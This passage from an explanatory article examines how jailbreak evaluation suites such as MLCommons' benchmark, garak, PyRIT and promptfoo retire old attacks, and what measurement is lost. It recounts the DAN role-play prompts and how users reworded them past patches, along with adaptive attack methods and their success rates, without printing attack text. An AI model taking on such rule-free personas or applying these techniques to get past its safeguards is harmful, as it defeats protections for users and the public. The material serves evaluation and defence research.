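# Retiring old jailbreak attacks from AI safety evaluations, and what is lost when they go

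## What a jailbreak evaluation suite contains and what it means to retire an attack

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for things like malware or help with fraud, and many also add filters around the model. To get around these safeguards, a user might put the same request in a story, give the model a character to play, or disguise the wording. The best-known examples are the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts, which users began circulating in December 2022 to get OpenAI's ChatGPT to play an AI without rules.

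Researchers use an evaluation suite to measure how well models resist jailbreaks. The suite consists of harmful requests, attacks, a judge and a scoring rule, all kept the same from one model to the next. Published attacks quickly become outdated as developers learn of them and newer models refuse them. The suite's maintainers must then decide whether to keep attacks that no longer work, and their decision changes what the suite's score means.

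### The parts of a suite

The engineering consortium MLCommons released a suite in October 2026 whose parts are unusually well documented. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) starts with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy. To choose them, the team ran a public set of about 12,000 prompts against twelve models and kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely. They ranked these by how many models had answered safely, and two people picked the final 24 per hazard from the top 75. The team wanted truly hazardous requests that most models already refuse, so that an attack has a refusal to overcome.

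An attack then rewrites the request. The benchmark has twelve attacks, all taken from earlier research or from practitioners. The rewritten request goes to one of eight target models, all with weights that anyone can download. Each model also receives every original request as a baseline.

The judge, which may be a person, a language model or a simple program, then classifies each response as a success or failure for the attacker. It is often the weakest part of the suite. When Maple and colleagues checked their judge, a chain of language models, against human labels, they found that it passed 16.4% of the harmful responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. Finally, a scoring rule combines the judgments into an overall score. Across all models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. Given the judge's error rates, the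 increase is more reliable than either figure alone, though the errors may not cancel out exactly.

Other suites define success differently. The open-source scanner *garak* judges DAN attacks by searching the response for telltale words such as "DAN" (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024). *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used a panel of five language models and required four of them to agree. Individually, the five found harm in between 20.0% and 66.5% of the same 6,840 responses. An attack on an unchanged model can therefore appear obsolete under one judge and still effective under another.

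### What the success rate counts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that the judge counts as successful:

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Suppose a suite has 50 harmful requests and four attack prompts. Applying every prompt to every request makes 200 attempts. If the judge counts 18 successes, the ASR is 18 ÷ 200, or 9%. If those successes fall on 15 different requests, and the suite instead counts a request as broken when any attack succeeds on it, the same responses give 15 ÷ 50, or 30%. Evaluations use both conventions. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a 2026 study of attack success rates, treats such choices about attempts and aggregation separately from the accuracy of the judge, since either can change the conclusion.

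Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the more general account in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An ASR estimates an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the tester draws from, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's method and resources. Comparing two ASRs is sound only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each suite measures its own accurately. Their analogy for an unsound comparison is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one, a flaw that no sample size could fix. Dropping attacks from a suite changes the conditions, so the ASRs before and after estimate different quantities, even if they have the same name.

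### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack sends prepared text. An adaptive attack rewrites its prompts in response to the model's replies, usually with a second language model doing the rewriting. According to *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), reading the replies lets the attacker learn where a defence works and where it fails.

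Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed templates. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports results for both on the same models. Against GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, fixed templates succeeded in 12.2% of cases and an adaptive attacker in 94%. Against Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the figures were 62.6% and 100%. The test was demanding because the researchers trained a separate attacker against each model. Franco used off-the-shelf adaptive methods on Anthropic's far stronger models and found lower success rates, but adaptive attacks still succeeded more often than static ones. Against Claude Opus 4.8, the best adaptive method succeeded in 8.52% of attempts and a group of static disguises in 0.17%.

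The line between static and adaptive attacks is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Some attacks in the MLCommons suite query a model repeatedly while composing a prompt, but the suite sends the finished prompt to each target once, without revising it, so the attack is static by then. If it fails, the tester learns that this text does not work on this model, but learns little about what the method could have produced using the new model's replies. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in garak, where many tests follow a set plan, and they added adaptive tests for that reason.

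### The history of the DAN prompts

According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), a 22-year-old student who gave his name as Walker posted the first version of the DAN prompt on a Reddit forum in December 2022. It told ChatGPT to pretend to be another AI, free of its maker's rules. Within days some users found that the prompt had stopped working and suspected that OpenAI had blocked it. They reworded it until it worked again and numbered the new versions DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* dates DAN 5.0 to 4 February 2023 and DAN 6.0 to three days later, and describes the exchange as something like an arms race.

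People soon began collecting jailbreak prompts. Alex Albert's website Jailbreak Chat, which Fortune (2023) profiled that April, gathered them from Reddit and other forums and let visitors vote on how well each one worked. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected prompts systematically for *Do Anything Now*. They took 15,140 prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from 14 sources: Reddit forums, Discord servers, prompt-sharing websites (including Albert's) and two existing datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mainly from the tags users had attached. Three people then relabelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

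Shen and colleagues compared each pair of prompts letter by letter and sorted the near-copies into 131 groups, only eleven of which had nine or more prompts. The earliest and most widely spread group contained the original DAN prompt and its close variants. Its first prompt in the data dates from 8 January 2023 and its last from 11 October 2023. They suggest that continued patching by companies such as OpenAI ended its spread, though they did not test that explanation.

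They tested whether the prompts worked by taking five from each of the eleven large groups, combining each prompt with 390 forbidden questions, and asking every combination five times, for 107,250 attempts in all. A response counted as a success only if it answered the question, not if it just described the topic in general terms. They ran the test on three date-stamped versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

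| Version of GPT-3.5 | ASR, plain questions | ASR, with jailbreak prompts | ASR, best single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| 13 June 2023 | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 |
| 6 November 2023 | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 |

The large drop in the middle column overstates the improvement in safety, because the November version still answered the plain questions (left column) as often as before. It answered them about four times as often as questions with a jailbreak prompt attached. It even refused to do a harmless sum when the researchers attached the prompts to it. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts themselves. When they reworded the prompts by machine, the average ASR rose back to between 0.27 and 0.39, and the best single prompt reached 0.857. Beating the original prompt's rate took fewer than ten rewordings on average.

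DAN is now the standard example of an attack thought obsolete, partly because its history is so well documented. The first post is dated, the variants are numbered, and a large study tracked the decline as it happened. Current results also suggest that the attack is obsolete. Franco's static group, which includes DAN-style role-play and five other disguises, succeeded 17 times in 46,956 attempts against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

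### What "dead" can refer to

People in the field call an attack dead when it stops working, but they can mean a prompt, a technique or a family of techniques. An attack prompt is one exact text, such as Walker's original post. An attack technique is the method that generates many such texts, in this case by writing a persona that claims exemption from the rules. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction formally, defining a single attack as a transformation that turns a harmful request *P* into a new prompt *P′*, and a method as a process that constructs a set of such transformations. A family includes all techniques that rely on the same kind of mechanism, such as role-play. The MLCommons taxonomy, which has its own names for the levels, sorts single-turn attacks into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms.

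A technique can still work after a particular prompt that uses it has stopped working. In November 2023, 39 of the 55 prompts tested on GPT-3.5 had an ASR below 0.1, yet light rewording restored many successes. In the MLCommons results of October 2026, role-play and template attacks had the highest mean rate of unsafe responses of any category, 35.7%, while encoding tricks and several other categories fell between 12.0% and 14.9%. MLCommons does not disclose the attacks it used, so outsiders can't tell how closely any of them resembles DAN. The 35.7% figure is also probably inflated, because the judge tends to flag safe responses as unsafe. Even so, the result suggests that role-play as a whole still works.

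It also differs from Franco's 17 successes, which the choice of targets helps explain. MLCommons tested eight open-weight models, three of them small, while Franco's figure comes from one of the strongest commercial models of 2026. The judges and the attack texts differed too. A claim that an attack no longer works is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level (prompt, technique or family), the model, and the judge.

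### Four ways to retire an attack

A retired attack is one that a suite's maintainers have deleted, switched off by default, left out of the score or stopped running. All four remove the attack from the headline result, but they differ greatly in how much they preserve.

| Form of retirement | What the maintainers do | What a later reader can still recover |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Remove the attack's text and code | Old scores that included it; the attack itself only if an earlier version of the suite survives |
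| Off by default | Keep the files but leave the attack out of a standard run | The exact text and the means to rerun it, but no results from standard runs |
| Excluded from the score | Run the attack but omit its results from the total | The model's responses, if the maintainers kept them, which a better judge could score again |
| No longer run | Stop applying the attack to new models | Rates for older models, and nothing for newer ones |

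Deleting attack prompts does the most damage when the suite is private, because outside readers would have no earlier copy to consult. MLCommons, for example, sensibly withholds its attack prompts so that developers cannot train against them. The DAN prompts are still available in garak, which lists the numbered versions with their prompt files but has them off by default.

MLCommons also excluded an attack from its score. It ran twelve attacks but reported eleven, because its judge could not handle the responses to the twelfth. The excluded attack had not failed, and without it one of the eight categories has no published result. MLCommons keeps full records for authorised auditors, so the gap could be filled without querying the models again.

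Franco's study shows the fourth form. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were both tested on the static group of attacks that includes DAN-style role-play, but their successor, Fable 5.1, was not. Franco gives no reason, although cost was the reason for dropping another attack method. The results table marks the missing entry "n/r", and a note explains that this is different from a measured zero. The rate on Fable 5 was 0.04%, so a reader who saw a blank cell would very likely assume a rate near zero for Fable 5.1, which may be correct but was not tested.

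Evaluators have good reasons to stop running an attack that every current model refuses. Running it costs money, and once nearly all models get the same near-perfect result (called saturation), it no longer helps tell them apart. But running it is also the only direct way to check whether the next model will still refuse it, so evaluators need to know when dropping a failed attack improves a measurement and when it hides a problem.

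## Reasons for removing attacks that no longer work

AI researchers often replace benchmarks that have become too easy for models, and most of their reasons, including saturation and cost, also apply to jailbreak suites. Old attacks can also give misleading results, because a low success rate may only mean that developers trained on the attack's text, and a long list of refusals can make a model look safer than it is. However, researchers developed most of these arguments for tests of ability, and some are weaker when applied to tests of security.

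### Tests that no longer separate models

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are also near the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores bunch together well below the ceiling, they call it stagnation, since better models may spread the scores out again. Their index uses the best and fifth-best scores on each benchmark:

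spread = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of that difference

saturation index = exp(−spread²)

The index approaches 1 as the gap between the scores shrinks relative to the noise. On Math-500, a set of 500 math problems, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. The standard error was 3.4 percentage points, which gives a spread of 0.30 and an index of 0.92.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study classes as high, and 14 of those reached 0.9. These counts depend heavily on how the study estimates noise. An ordinary standard error uses the number of test items, but Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of that number so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate. This makes the noise look larger and the benchmarks more saturated. With the ordinary formula, the index for Math-500 would be about 0.14. When the team varied this setting,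 the order of the benchmarks barely changed, but as few as 18% stayed in the same band out of five. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the finding that about half of the benchmarks are saturated.

In a model that included all the benchmarks' properties, greater age and smaller test sets predicted saturation most consistently. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error. Age alone was a weaker predictor. Of the benchmarks from the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with private test sets did no better than those with public ones, but only four of the 60 were private.

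The sample included AIR-Bench, a safety test based on regulations and policies. It had no jailbreak suite, but the same calculation applies to one. If a suite makes 200 attempts with an old attack, and the best model refuses all 200 while the fifth-best refuses 199, the index would be 0.93. Anyone who only wants to rank the models could then drop the attack with almost no effect on the ranking.

### The cost of running old attacks

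*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens (the word fragments providers usually charge by) 13 attack methods used against Meta's Llama-3-8B. The average per harmful request ranged from about 900 tokens for CodeAttacker, which fills in a fixed template, to 444,000 for LLM-Adaptive, which searches for effective wording by repeated trials. At these rates, running CodeAttacker on all 264 requests in the MLCommons suite would take about half as many tokens as running LLM-Adaptive on one.

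Cost is therefore a good reason to stop running an expensive adaptive search that keeps failing, but a weak one for dropping fixed prompts such as DAN, which are the most likely to be retired. The judge adds to the cost because it has to read every response. The most accurate judge that Xu and colleagues tested used 18 times as many tokens as a small dedicated classifier, but evaluators could use the small classifier for old attacks and check only the responses it flags.

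### Attacks that developers have trained against

Developers can use published attacks as training data. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a method that teaches a model to treat a disguised request as it would treat the plain one. Its training examples came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests that many jailbreak studies use as a test. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) paired 100 HarmBench requests with publicly released jailbreak versions of them for training, then tested on 100 different requests in the same format. This is a sensible way to make models safer, but if an evaluator later runs the same prompts on a model trained this way, a low attack success rate partly reflects that training.

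It is hard to say how much this inflates results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten filters from companies and researchers that block harmful requests. The best one overall correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public sources but only 33.8% of 145 new prompts. Young suggests that the filters had been trained on the public prompts. But the new prompts also differed in kind. Many were disguised as business or academic requests, which may be harder to recognise regardless of training. Xu and colleagues looked for a similar effect in chat models and concluded that exposure to HarmBench alone could not explain why newer models resist attacks better.

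Models may also learn to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak. In the MLCommons results, three of the five larger models gave unsafe responses less often under attack than on the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be reacting to the style of the attack instead of the harmful request inside it, as GPT-3.5 did in November 2023 when it refused a harmless sum. They also list other possible causes, including judge errors and models misreading the disguised text. If style is the explanation, adding well-known attacks to a suite could make a model look safer than it would with no attacks, which would be a strong reason to remove them from the score.

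Keeping a test private should slow this process. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes BenchRisk, an attempt to rate benchmarks' safeguards. It lists ways a benchmark can mislead its users, rates the severity of each, and gives credit for precautions. One risk is that developers may run a benchmark as often as they like and tune their models to it. This risk has a severity of 0.8, and restricting access cuts its likelihood by 70%, which earns the benchmark 0.56 points.

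Of the 26 benchmarks, 24 scored 28 or less out of 100 on longevity, meaning protection against losing value over time. The exceptions were AILuminate, MLCommons's general safety benchmark, which scored 75, and the private version of the ARC-AGI puzzle test, which scored 52. Anthropic's public collection of attacks on its own models scored 5. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the academic norm of publishing data so that others can repeat the work.

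The scores are based on expert opinion about precautions, not measurements of how long the benchmarks stayed useful. Some of the people behind BenchRisk also worked on AILuminate. The BenchRisk team compared longevity scores with how quickly benchmarks saturated, but had suitable data for only seven benchmarks and called that far too few to draw conclusions from. Akhtar and colleagues' finding that privacy makes no difference is equally tentative, because they had only four private benchmarks. Neither study establishes how much longer a secret attack stays useful.

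### Changes in the jailbreaks people use

A suite of old attacks may also stop resembling what users try. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks dated from February to December 2023, along with 19,650 ordinary requests. When they trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

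About 3,000 of these jailbreaks are simulated. The researchers had archived vote counts for 76 prompts on Albert's Jailbreak Chat website, but no record of how often people used them. So they drew ten prompts for each day, assuming that novices choose the prompts with the most votes overall and experienced users choose those gaining votes fastest, and giving the two groups equal weight. They then attached a different harmful request to each prompt. Most of the other 900 or so jailbreaks came from prompts that Shen and colleagues had gathered. Piet and colleagues checked and relabelled these because many did not suit their purpose.

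The researchers conclude that jailbreaks change slowly enough for a detector to keep up by retraining each week on its own past decisions. A detector that had seen only the first month's jailbreaks still caught about 94% of those near the end of the year. Their simulation probably accounts for some of this slowness, since a once-popular jailbreak can keep its votes, and so stay in the sample, long after people stop using it. But if jailbreaks do change this slowly, there is less reason to retire old ones quickly.

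Unfamiliar kinds of attack were a much bigger problem. The main dataset covers only single-message prompts written by people, so the team also tried two methods that generate attacks automatically. Even the regularly retrained detector caught only 10% of the successful attacks from one method and 14% from the other. This is a better argument for adding new families of attack to a suite than for removing old prompts.

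### False reassurance and the criteria for retirement

Attacks that no longer work can hide how often a model fails against those that do. Suppose a developer announces that its model refused 95 of 100 attacks, but 90 of the 100 fail against every current model. Of the ten attacks that still work on some models, five succeeded against this one.

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues argue in *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) that outdated tests survive partly because AI companies have little reason to abandon a test on which their models do well, and because changing tests can disrupt leaderboards and undercut earlier claims. The people who built a benchmark may also want to protect their work and reputation. This argument about incentives is not evidence that any company has kept old jailbreaks for these reasons. Incentives can also favour removal, for instance when researchers want a new suite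 to look harder than its rivals.

The same paper proposes seven criteria for deprecating a benchmark, which means no longer using all or part of it to evaluate current and future models. It offers them as flexible guidance, without numerical thresholds. The criteria are meant for whole benchmarks, but each has a counterpart for a single jailbreak attack.

| Criterion | What it would mean for an attack | Reasonable response |
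|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Nearly all current models refuse it | Leave it out of rankings |
| Contamination | Developers have trained on its published text | Write new prompts that use the same technique |
| Statistical bias | The suite has many near-copies, so one defence earns many passes | Remove the copies and keep one |
| High annotation error rate | The judge often misreads responses to it | Fix the judge and score the responses again |
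| Task obsolescence | It depends on a feature that providers have removed | Remove it for the systems affected |
| Invalidated assumptions | It assumes one message to a chatbot, but the product is now an agent that uses tools | Replace it with a test that fits the product |
| Semantic drift | The developer now permits content that the suite counts as harmful | Change the harmful requests and keep the attack |

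Few of these problems call for removing an attack completely. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that contamination and bias may need only partial deprecation, which repairs the benchmark, while obsolete tasks and invalid assumptions usually require full deprecation. Obsolescence is the clearest reason to remove a jailbreak. Some attacks rely on seeing the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, and they can't run in their original form if the provider hides those probabilities. But another provider may still show them, so the attack is obsolete only for particular systems.

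Saturation is the usual reason for calling an attack dead, but it supports one of the mildest responses in the table. San Joaquin and colleagues define saturation as a loss of information about a model's capabilities, but a jailbreak suite also has to provide information about the model's defences.

### Solved problems and refused attacks

A model shows ability when it solves a hard mathematics problem it has not seen before. If all the leading models can solve every problem in a well-designed set, testers can reasonably conclude that the models have mastered that kind of problem and move on to harder ones. Akhtar and colleagues agree that such saturation is a sign of progress when it reflects real mastery.

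A refused attack shows only that some defence stopped that input on the day of the test. The defence may be separate from the model. Piet and colleagues point out that companies can update a separate detector much more often than the model, so a service's defences can change while the model stays the same. The attacker also chooses what to try next and needs only one input that works. In the example of 200 attempts, the single success that did not change the ranking could be a usable jailbreak.

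An attack can also seem obsolete because it fails on several models, even though it still works on others. Xu and colleagues recorded a success rate of 0% for LLM-Adaptive on OpenAI's o1-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max. An evaluator who tested only those three models might have retired the attack, but it succeeded 99% of the time on DeepSeek-V3 and 95% on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Xu and colleagues credit better safety training for the low rates on newer models. Access may matter too, because the first three models were available only through their companies' interfaces, while the other two had public weights, which give this kind of attack more information to use. GPT-3.5 is an exception, since it was also closed and the attack succeeded 95% of the time.

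Capability tests have some of the same limits. A correct answer is evidence about one version of a model on one day, and a later version may get the problem wrong. If the model saw the answer during training, its success may not show any general ability. The more important difference is that a lost ability usually shows up as a worse answer for an ordinary user, while a lost defence may go unnoticed until someone looks for it.

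An attacker needs only one gap, and this can also be an argument for retiring old attacks. If a model's refusal of one known attack is weak evidence that it would refuse others, then its refusal of a hundred may not be much stronger evidence, especially if they are variations on the same idea. An evaluator with a limited budget would probably find more weaknesses by trying new methods. Running a large archive of old prompts could even do harm if it used up the money for that search.

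How much the objection matters therefore depends on what the test is for. It is weak against removing a saturated attack from a ranking of current models, because a ranking only has to show how they differ. It is much stronger when a company is deciding whether to release a new version, because the old refusals came from a different system. The company needs to know whether the new version still blocks the attack, and checking a fixed prompt costs very little.

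## How red-teaming tools and benchmarks drop an attack

San Joaquin and colleagues propose criteria that rely on maintainers working out what is wrong with a test before deciding what to do about it. The public documentation of jailbreak tools rarely shows that process. Maintainers of open-source scanners tend to keep old attacks but exclude them from the default run. Benchmark developers choose a set of attacks for each release and may never mention the ones they left out.

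### The active switch in garak

NVIDIA maintains garak and publishes the tool's DAN prompts and their settings. Garak organises its tests into probes, each of which combines one or more prompts with suitable detectors (garak's term for judges). The current version has more than 190 probes.

When a user tests a model with garak, the program runs every probe whose "active" setting is true. It sends each prompt five times by default, because a model's replies vary, and reports each probe's failure rate. Inactive probes stay in the package. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the program lists them with a sleep symbol, and a user can run any of them by name. One of the page's two worked examples runs DAN 11.0, an inactive probe.

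The November 2026 documentation for garak covers 19 DAN-type probes, and only three of them run by default.

| DAN-type probes in garak | Tier | Run by default? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 named prompts, including seven numbered DAN versions | 9 | No |
| A sample from about 700 collected jailbreaks | 1 | Yes |
| The full collection of about 700 | 1 | No |
| Variations built from parts of DAN 11.0 | 2 | Yes |
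| AutoDAN, a method that generates new prompts during the test | 2 | No |
| AutoDAN with stored prompts | 2 | Yes |

A probe may be inactive for reasons other than retirement. The full collection is probably off because the sample takes less time. The live version of AutoDAN needs a second language model to write its prompts, so the developers provide a stored set "for speed". A March 2026 list from NVIDIA also has live search off and stored prompts on for two other search methods, GCG and TAP. A routine scan with stored prompts takes much less computation, but the attacks no longer adapt to the new model.

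The 14 named prompts, by contrast, have no stored or shortened version to replace them. They are unlikely to have been dropped to save computation, since running all 14 would take only 70 replies if each probe contains a single prompt, as the descriptions suggest.

Age doesn't explain the difference either. The active sample is drawn from about 700 jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected up to December 2023. These jailbreaks are about as old as the prompts NVIDIA has switched off, and probably include close copies of some of them.

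### What tier 9 means

Each probe also has a tier, which helps users who can run only some of the tests. Garak's developers give more weight to probes that reveal a security risk, involve a common weakness or test resistance to adversarial prompts. In tier 1, either a low pass rate or a low score relative to other models may indicate a problem. In tier 2, only the relative score matters. In tier 3, how much a result matters depends on how the user plans to use the model.

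The numbering then jumps to tier 9, defined as "Duplicated, deprecated, fluctuating, or non-adversarial probe." The developers say these probes are "OK to ignore for now" unless they involve a content-safety issue that other tests miss.

The definition covers four situations. Dropping a probe that duplicates another loses little as long as the other one stays in use. An attack whose results fluctuate may still work some of the time, unlike a dead attack. A non-adversarial probe was never an attack. "Deprecated" means only that the developers no longer recommend the probe, whatever the reason. An attack that every current model refuses would presumably be labeled deprecated, since it doesn't fit the other three categories.

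The documentation for the 14 DAN probes does not indicate which of these reasons applies. The probes are tagged as adversarial, which rules out one. Duplication seems the most likely reason for the numbered versions, since users produced them by rewording earlier ones and an active probe already tests variations on DAN 11.0. Two "developer mode" prompts may be obsolete, because they were written specifically for GPT-3.5. But these are guesses from the descriptions, and NVIDIA could have had other reasons.

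The developers also sketch an alternative set of tiers, based on whether an attacker could exploit a deployed system. In that version, tier 9 contains deprecated probes, probes with no security impact and "probes with poor support". The developers call the two sets compatible, but poor support is another possible reason for ignoring a DAN prompt, and it would concern the state of the code rather than how models respond.

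The same page puts the DAN family "generally" in tier 1, although 14 of the family's 19 probes are in tier 9. This probably doesn't reflect a disagreement about DAN and may just be loose writing, because the page also puts encoding attacks generally in tier 3, while NVIDIA's March list has all of them in tier 1 or 2. The mismatch could still confuse someone who has to act on a result. Suppose DAN 9.0 succeeds once in five tries against a new model. Under the alternative definition of tier 1, any pass rate below 100% suggests a possible vulnerability, but under tier 9 the user may ignore the result.

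The number of entries in Tier 9 is also a poor measure of how many jailbreaks have stopped working, because the tier mixes old attacks with tests that were never jailbreaks. In March it already held the same 14 DAN probes, alongside blank prompts, standard strings for checking antivirus and spam filters, and several sets of plain harmful questions.

garak is better at recording what happened in a particular run. According to garak's *FAQ*, each run produces a report file with every prompt, every response and the scores. An auditor can therefore check whether DAN 9.0 ran, and would not find a zero where there was no test. Someone who sees only a summary would have to know the full list of probes to notice that it was missing.

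The reasons for changing a tier are harder to find. For example, NVIDIA's release notes for version 0.12 have a one-line entry about resetting the tiers of some probes that check for memorised text. The entry links to the code change, so a determined reader could probably find out who made it and when. A short note on the DAN probes giving the reason, the date and the models tested would save readers that search.

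### Defaults in PyRIT and promptfoo

Microsoft's open-source toolkit PyRIT leaves more of the choice to the user. According to Microsoft's *pyrit.datasets.TextJailBreak*, PyRIT has a folder of jailbreak templates, including DAN, and users can pick a file by name or let the program choose one at random. They can also select attack techniques more generally, by name or by tags such as "single_turn", "default" and "light".

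If the user doesn't choose which attacks to run, the default depends on the test. Microsoft's general documentation gives "ALL" as the default for a scenario, PyRIT's term for a packaged series of attacks. However, Microsoft's *PyRIT Scan*, a guide from December 2025, shows a scenario with 23 attack strategies in easy, moderate and difficult groups, and its default is "easy". Someone who accepts that default won't run the strategies in the other groups, though they remain available. The labels don't show whether an attack still works on current models.

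PyRIT's jailbreak scenario also leaves out the plain requests by default, although most of its other scenarios include them. Leaving them out makes it harder to judge an old attack. A tester who ran only the jailbreaks on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 would have seen a low success rate and missed that the model was still answering the plain requests.

On its *Releases* page for version 0.10.0 of the software, Microsoft promises to follow a deprecation strategy "whenever arguments or classes change". Arguments and classes are parts of the program's code, and a sudden change to them could break users' scripts. The promise does not mention attack templates, whose removal could disrupt a comparison between two models without causing an error message.

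The testing tool promptfoo separates old-style jailbreak templates from its other attacks. According to Promptfoo's *Jailbreak Templates Strategy*, users turn the templates on by adding a line to the configuration file. The program then applies one template to each test case unless the user asks for more. The page lists newer techniques that the templates don't cover, and recommends adaptive and multi-technique attacks for more complete testing.

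This advice is sensible for finding weaknesses in a new system, and it doesn't require deleting the templates. But it means two companies could both truthfully report that they had tested with promptfoo, even if only one had tried any of the old prompts. Their configuration files would show the difference, if they published them.

### How MLCommons chooses its attacks

MLCommons has published a much more detailed procedure for choosing attacks. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) describe how the team searched academic databases, code repositories and practitioners' lists for material from 2015 to 2025, then sorted the attacks by mechanism to create the benchmark's taxonomy.

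MLCommons excludes studies "when attacks do not transfer to modern LLMs". This is the closest thing to a retirement rule in its documents, but it applies when an attack is first considered. MLCommons does not specify which models are modern, how many of them must resist the attack, or how low the success rate has to be. These details could affect whether an attack is excluded, since an attack such as LLM-Adaptive can fail completely on some recent models and almost always work on others.

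The rules for adding attacks are more specific. The working group can add an attack from outside the literature search if members agree that it has attracted substantial press coverage, spread quickly among practitioners or drawn interest from external organizations that want to test for it. The group has no equivalent rule for removing an attack once the attention fades or models learn to refuse it.

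The team can delete a whole branch of the taxonomy only if no "real or reasonably expected attacks" support it. An old jailbreak would presumably still count as real. In its announcement of the methodology, MLCommons (2026) promises to review the taxonomy periodically and invites researchers to contribute new attacks, but does not discuss removing old ones.

The October 2026 benchmark applies this methodology. It uses what MLCommons calls Tier 1 mechanisms, the ones that count towards the reported results. This label is unrelated to garak's tier 1. Maple and colleagues included at least one mechanism from each of the eight categories. But they assigned each of the twelve attacks to a single mechanism, so at least five of the taxonomy's seventeen mechanisms have no attack. They plan to add more in later releases.

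Many attacks have settings that affect how well they work. To choose the settings, the team tried each attack on about 15 harmful requests and three models: Google's Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. People and language models judged the responses, and the team kept the settings with the highest success rates.

This avoids dismissing a technique because of one badly chosen setting. However, all three models date from 2024 or early 2025, while the benchmark's targets include much newer ones such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The settings that worked best on the old models may not work best on the new ones, so an attack could look weaker than it is.

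Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates in the original papers. They suggest that the earlier studies may have defined success differently or tested more vulnerable models, and that some attacks work mainly on the model their inventors optimised them for. The benchmark still includes some attacks that are several years old, so age alone did not exclude an attack. Maple and colleagues give no minimum success rate for keeping one.

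An attack can also lose part of its share of the test. When an attack produced an invalid or incomplete prompt, the team replaced that prompt with a valid one from another attack in the same category. This keeps the category at full size but gives less weight to attacks that often produce broken prompts. The published results do not show how often the team replaced prompts.

It is also unclear how the replacement works in every category. The twelve attacks cover eight categories, so at least four categories can have only one attack each, and any replacement there would have to come from outside the twelve.

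The best-explained decision concerns an attack that the team kept. They had intended to exclude any model that helped write the attacks from the list of targets, since the prompts might work unusually well on it. After running the tests, they discovered that one attack had used Qwen2.5-7B to generate prompts and that a version of the same model was among the eight targets. They kept both, disclosed the overlap and calculated how much difference removing the attack could make to that model's result:

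largest possible fall in the unsafe-response rate = (1 − *R*) ÷ 10

Here *R* is the model's unsafe-response rate across all eleven scored attacks, which have roughly equal weight. Removing the attack would lower *R* most if every response to it were unsafe. If *R* were 40%, for example, it could fall by at most six percentage points. The team concluded that the model's grade would stay the same.

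Readers can check this reasoning without knowing what the attack was. MLCommons could explain retiring an attack in much the same way, by giving the attack's category, the reason for retiring it and the possible effect on the score.

### What an outsider can learn about a removal

Maple and colleagues currently withhold the names of the attacks in each category, which attacks are paired with which requests, the final prompts and the code. They keep records of each attack's origin, settings and validation results for authorised auditors, and one member organisation has already reviewed the attack implementations.

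Outsiders know about the attack the team left out of the score only because MLCommons chose to disclose it. If the next release replaced the current role-play attack with another, the category and the total number of attacks could both stay the same, and the published figures would not show the change.

A change in the category's success rate would not show that an attack had been replaced, because MLCommons also changes the models, requests and judge between releases. An auditor with access to both sets of records could identify the replacement and, if the old prompts still existed, run them on the new models.

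Someone studying garak can read the text of DAN 9.0 and run it on any model, but can't tell why NVIDIA switched it off. NVIDIA could publish the reason while keeping the prompt public, and MLCommons could publish its reason for dropping an attack without revealing the prompt.

### Dropping weak attacks in FAR.AI's tests

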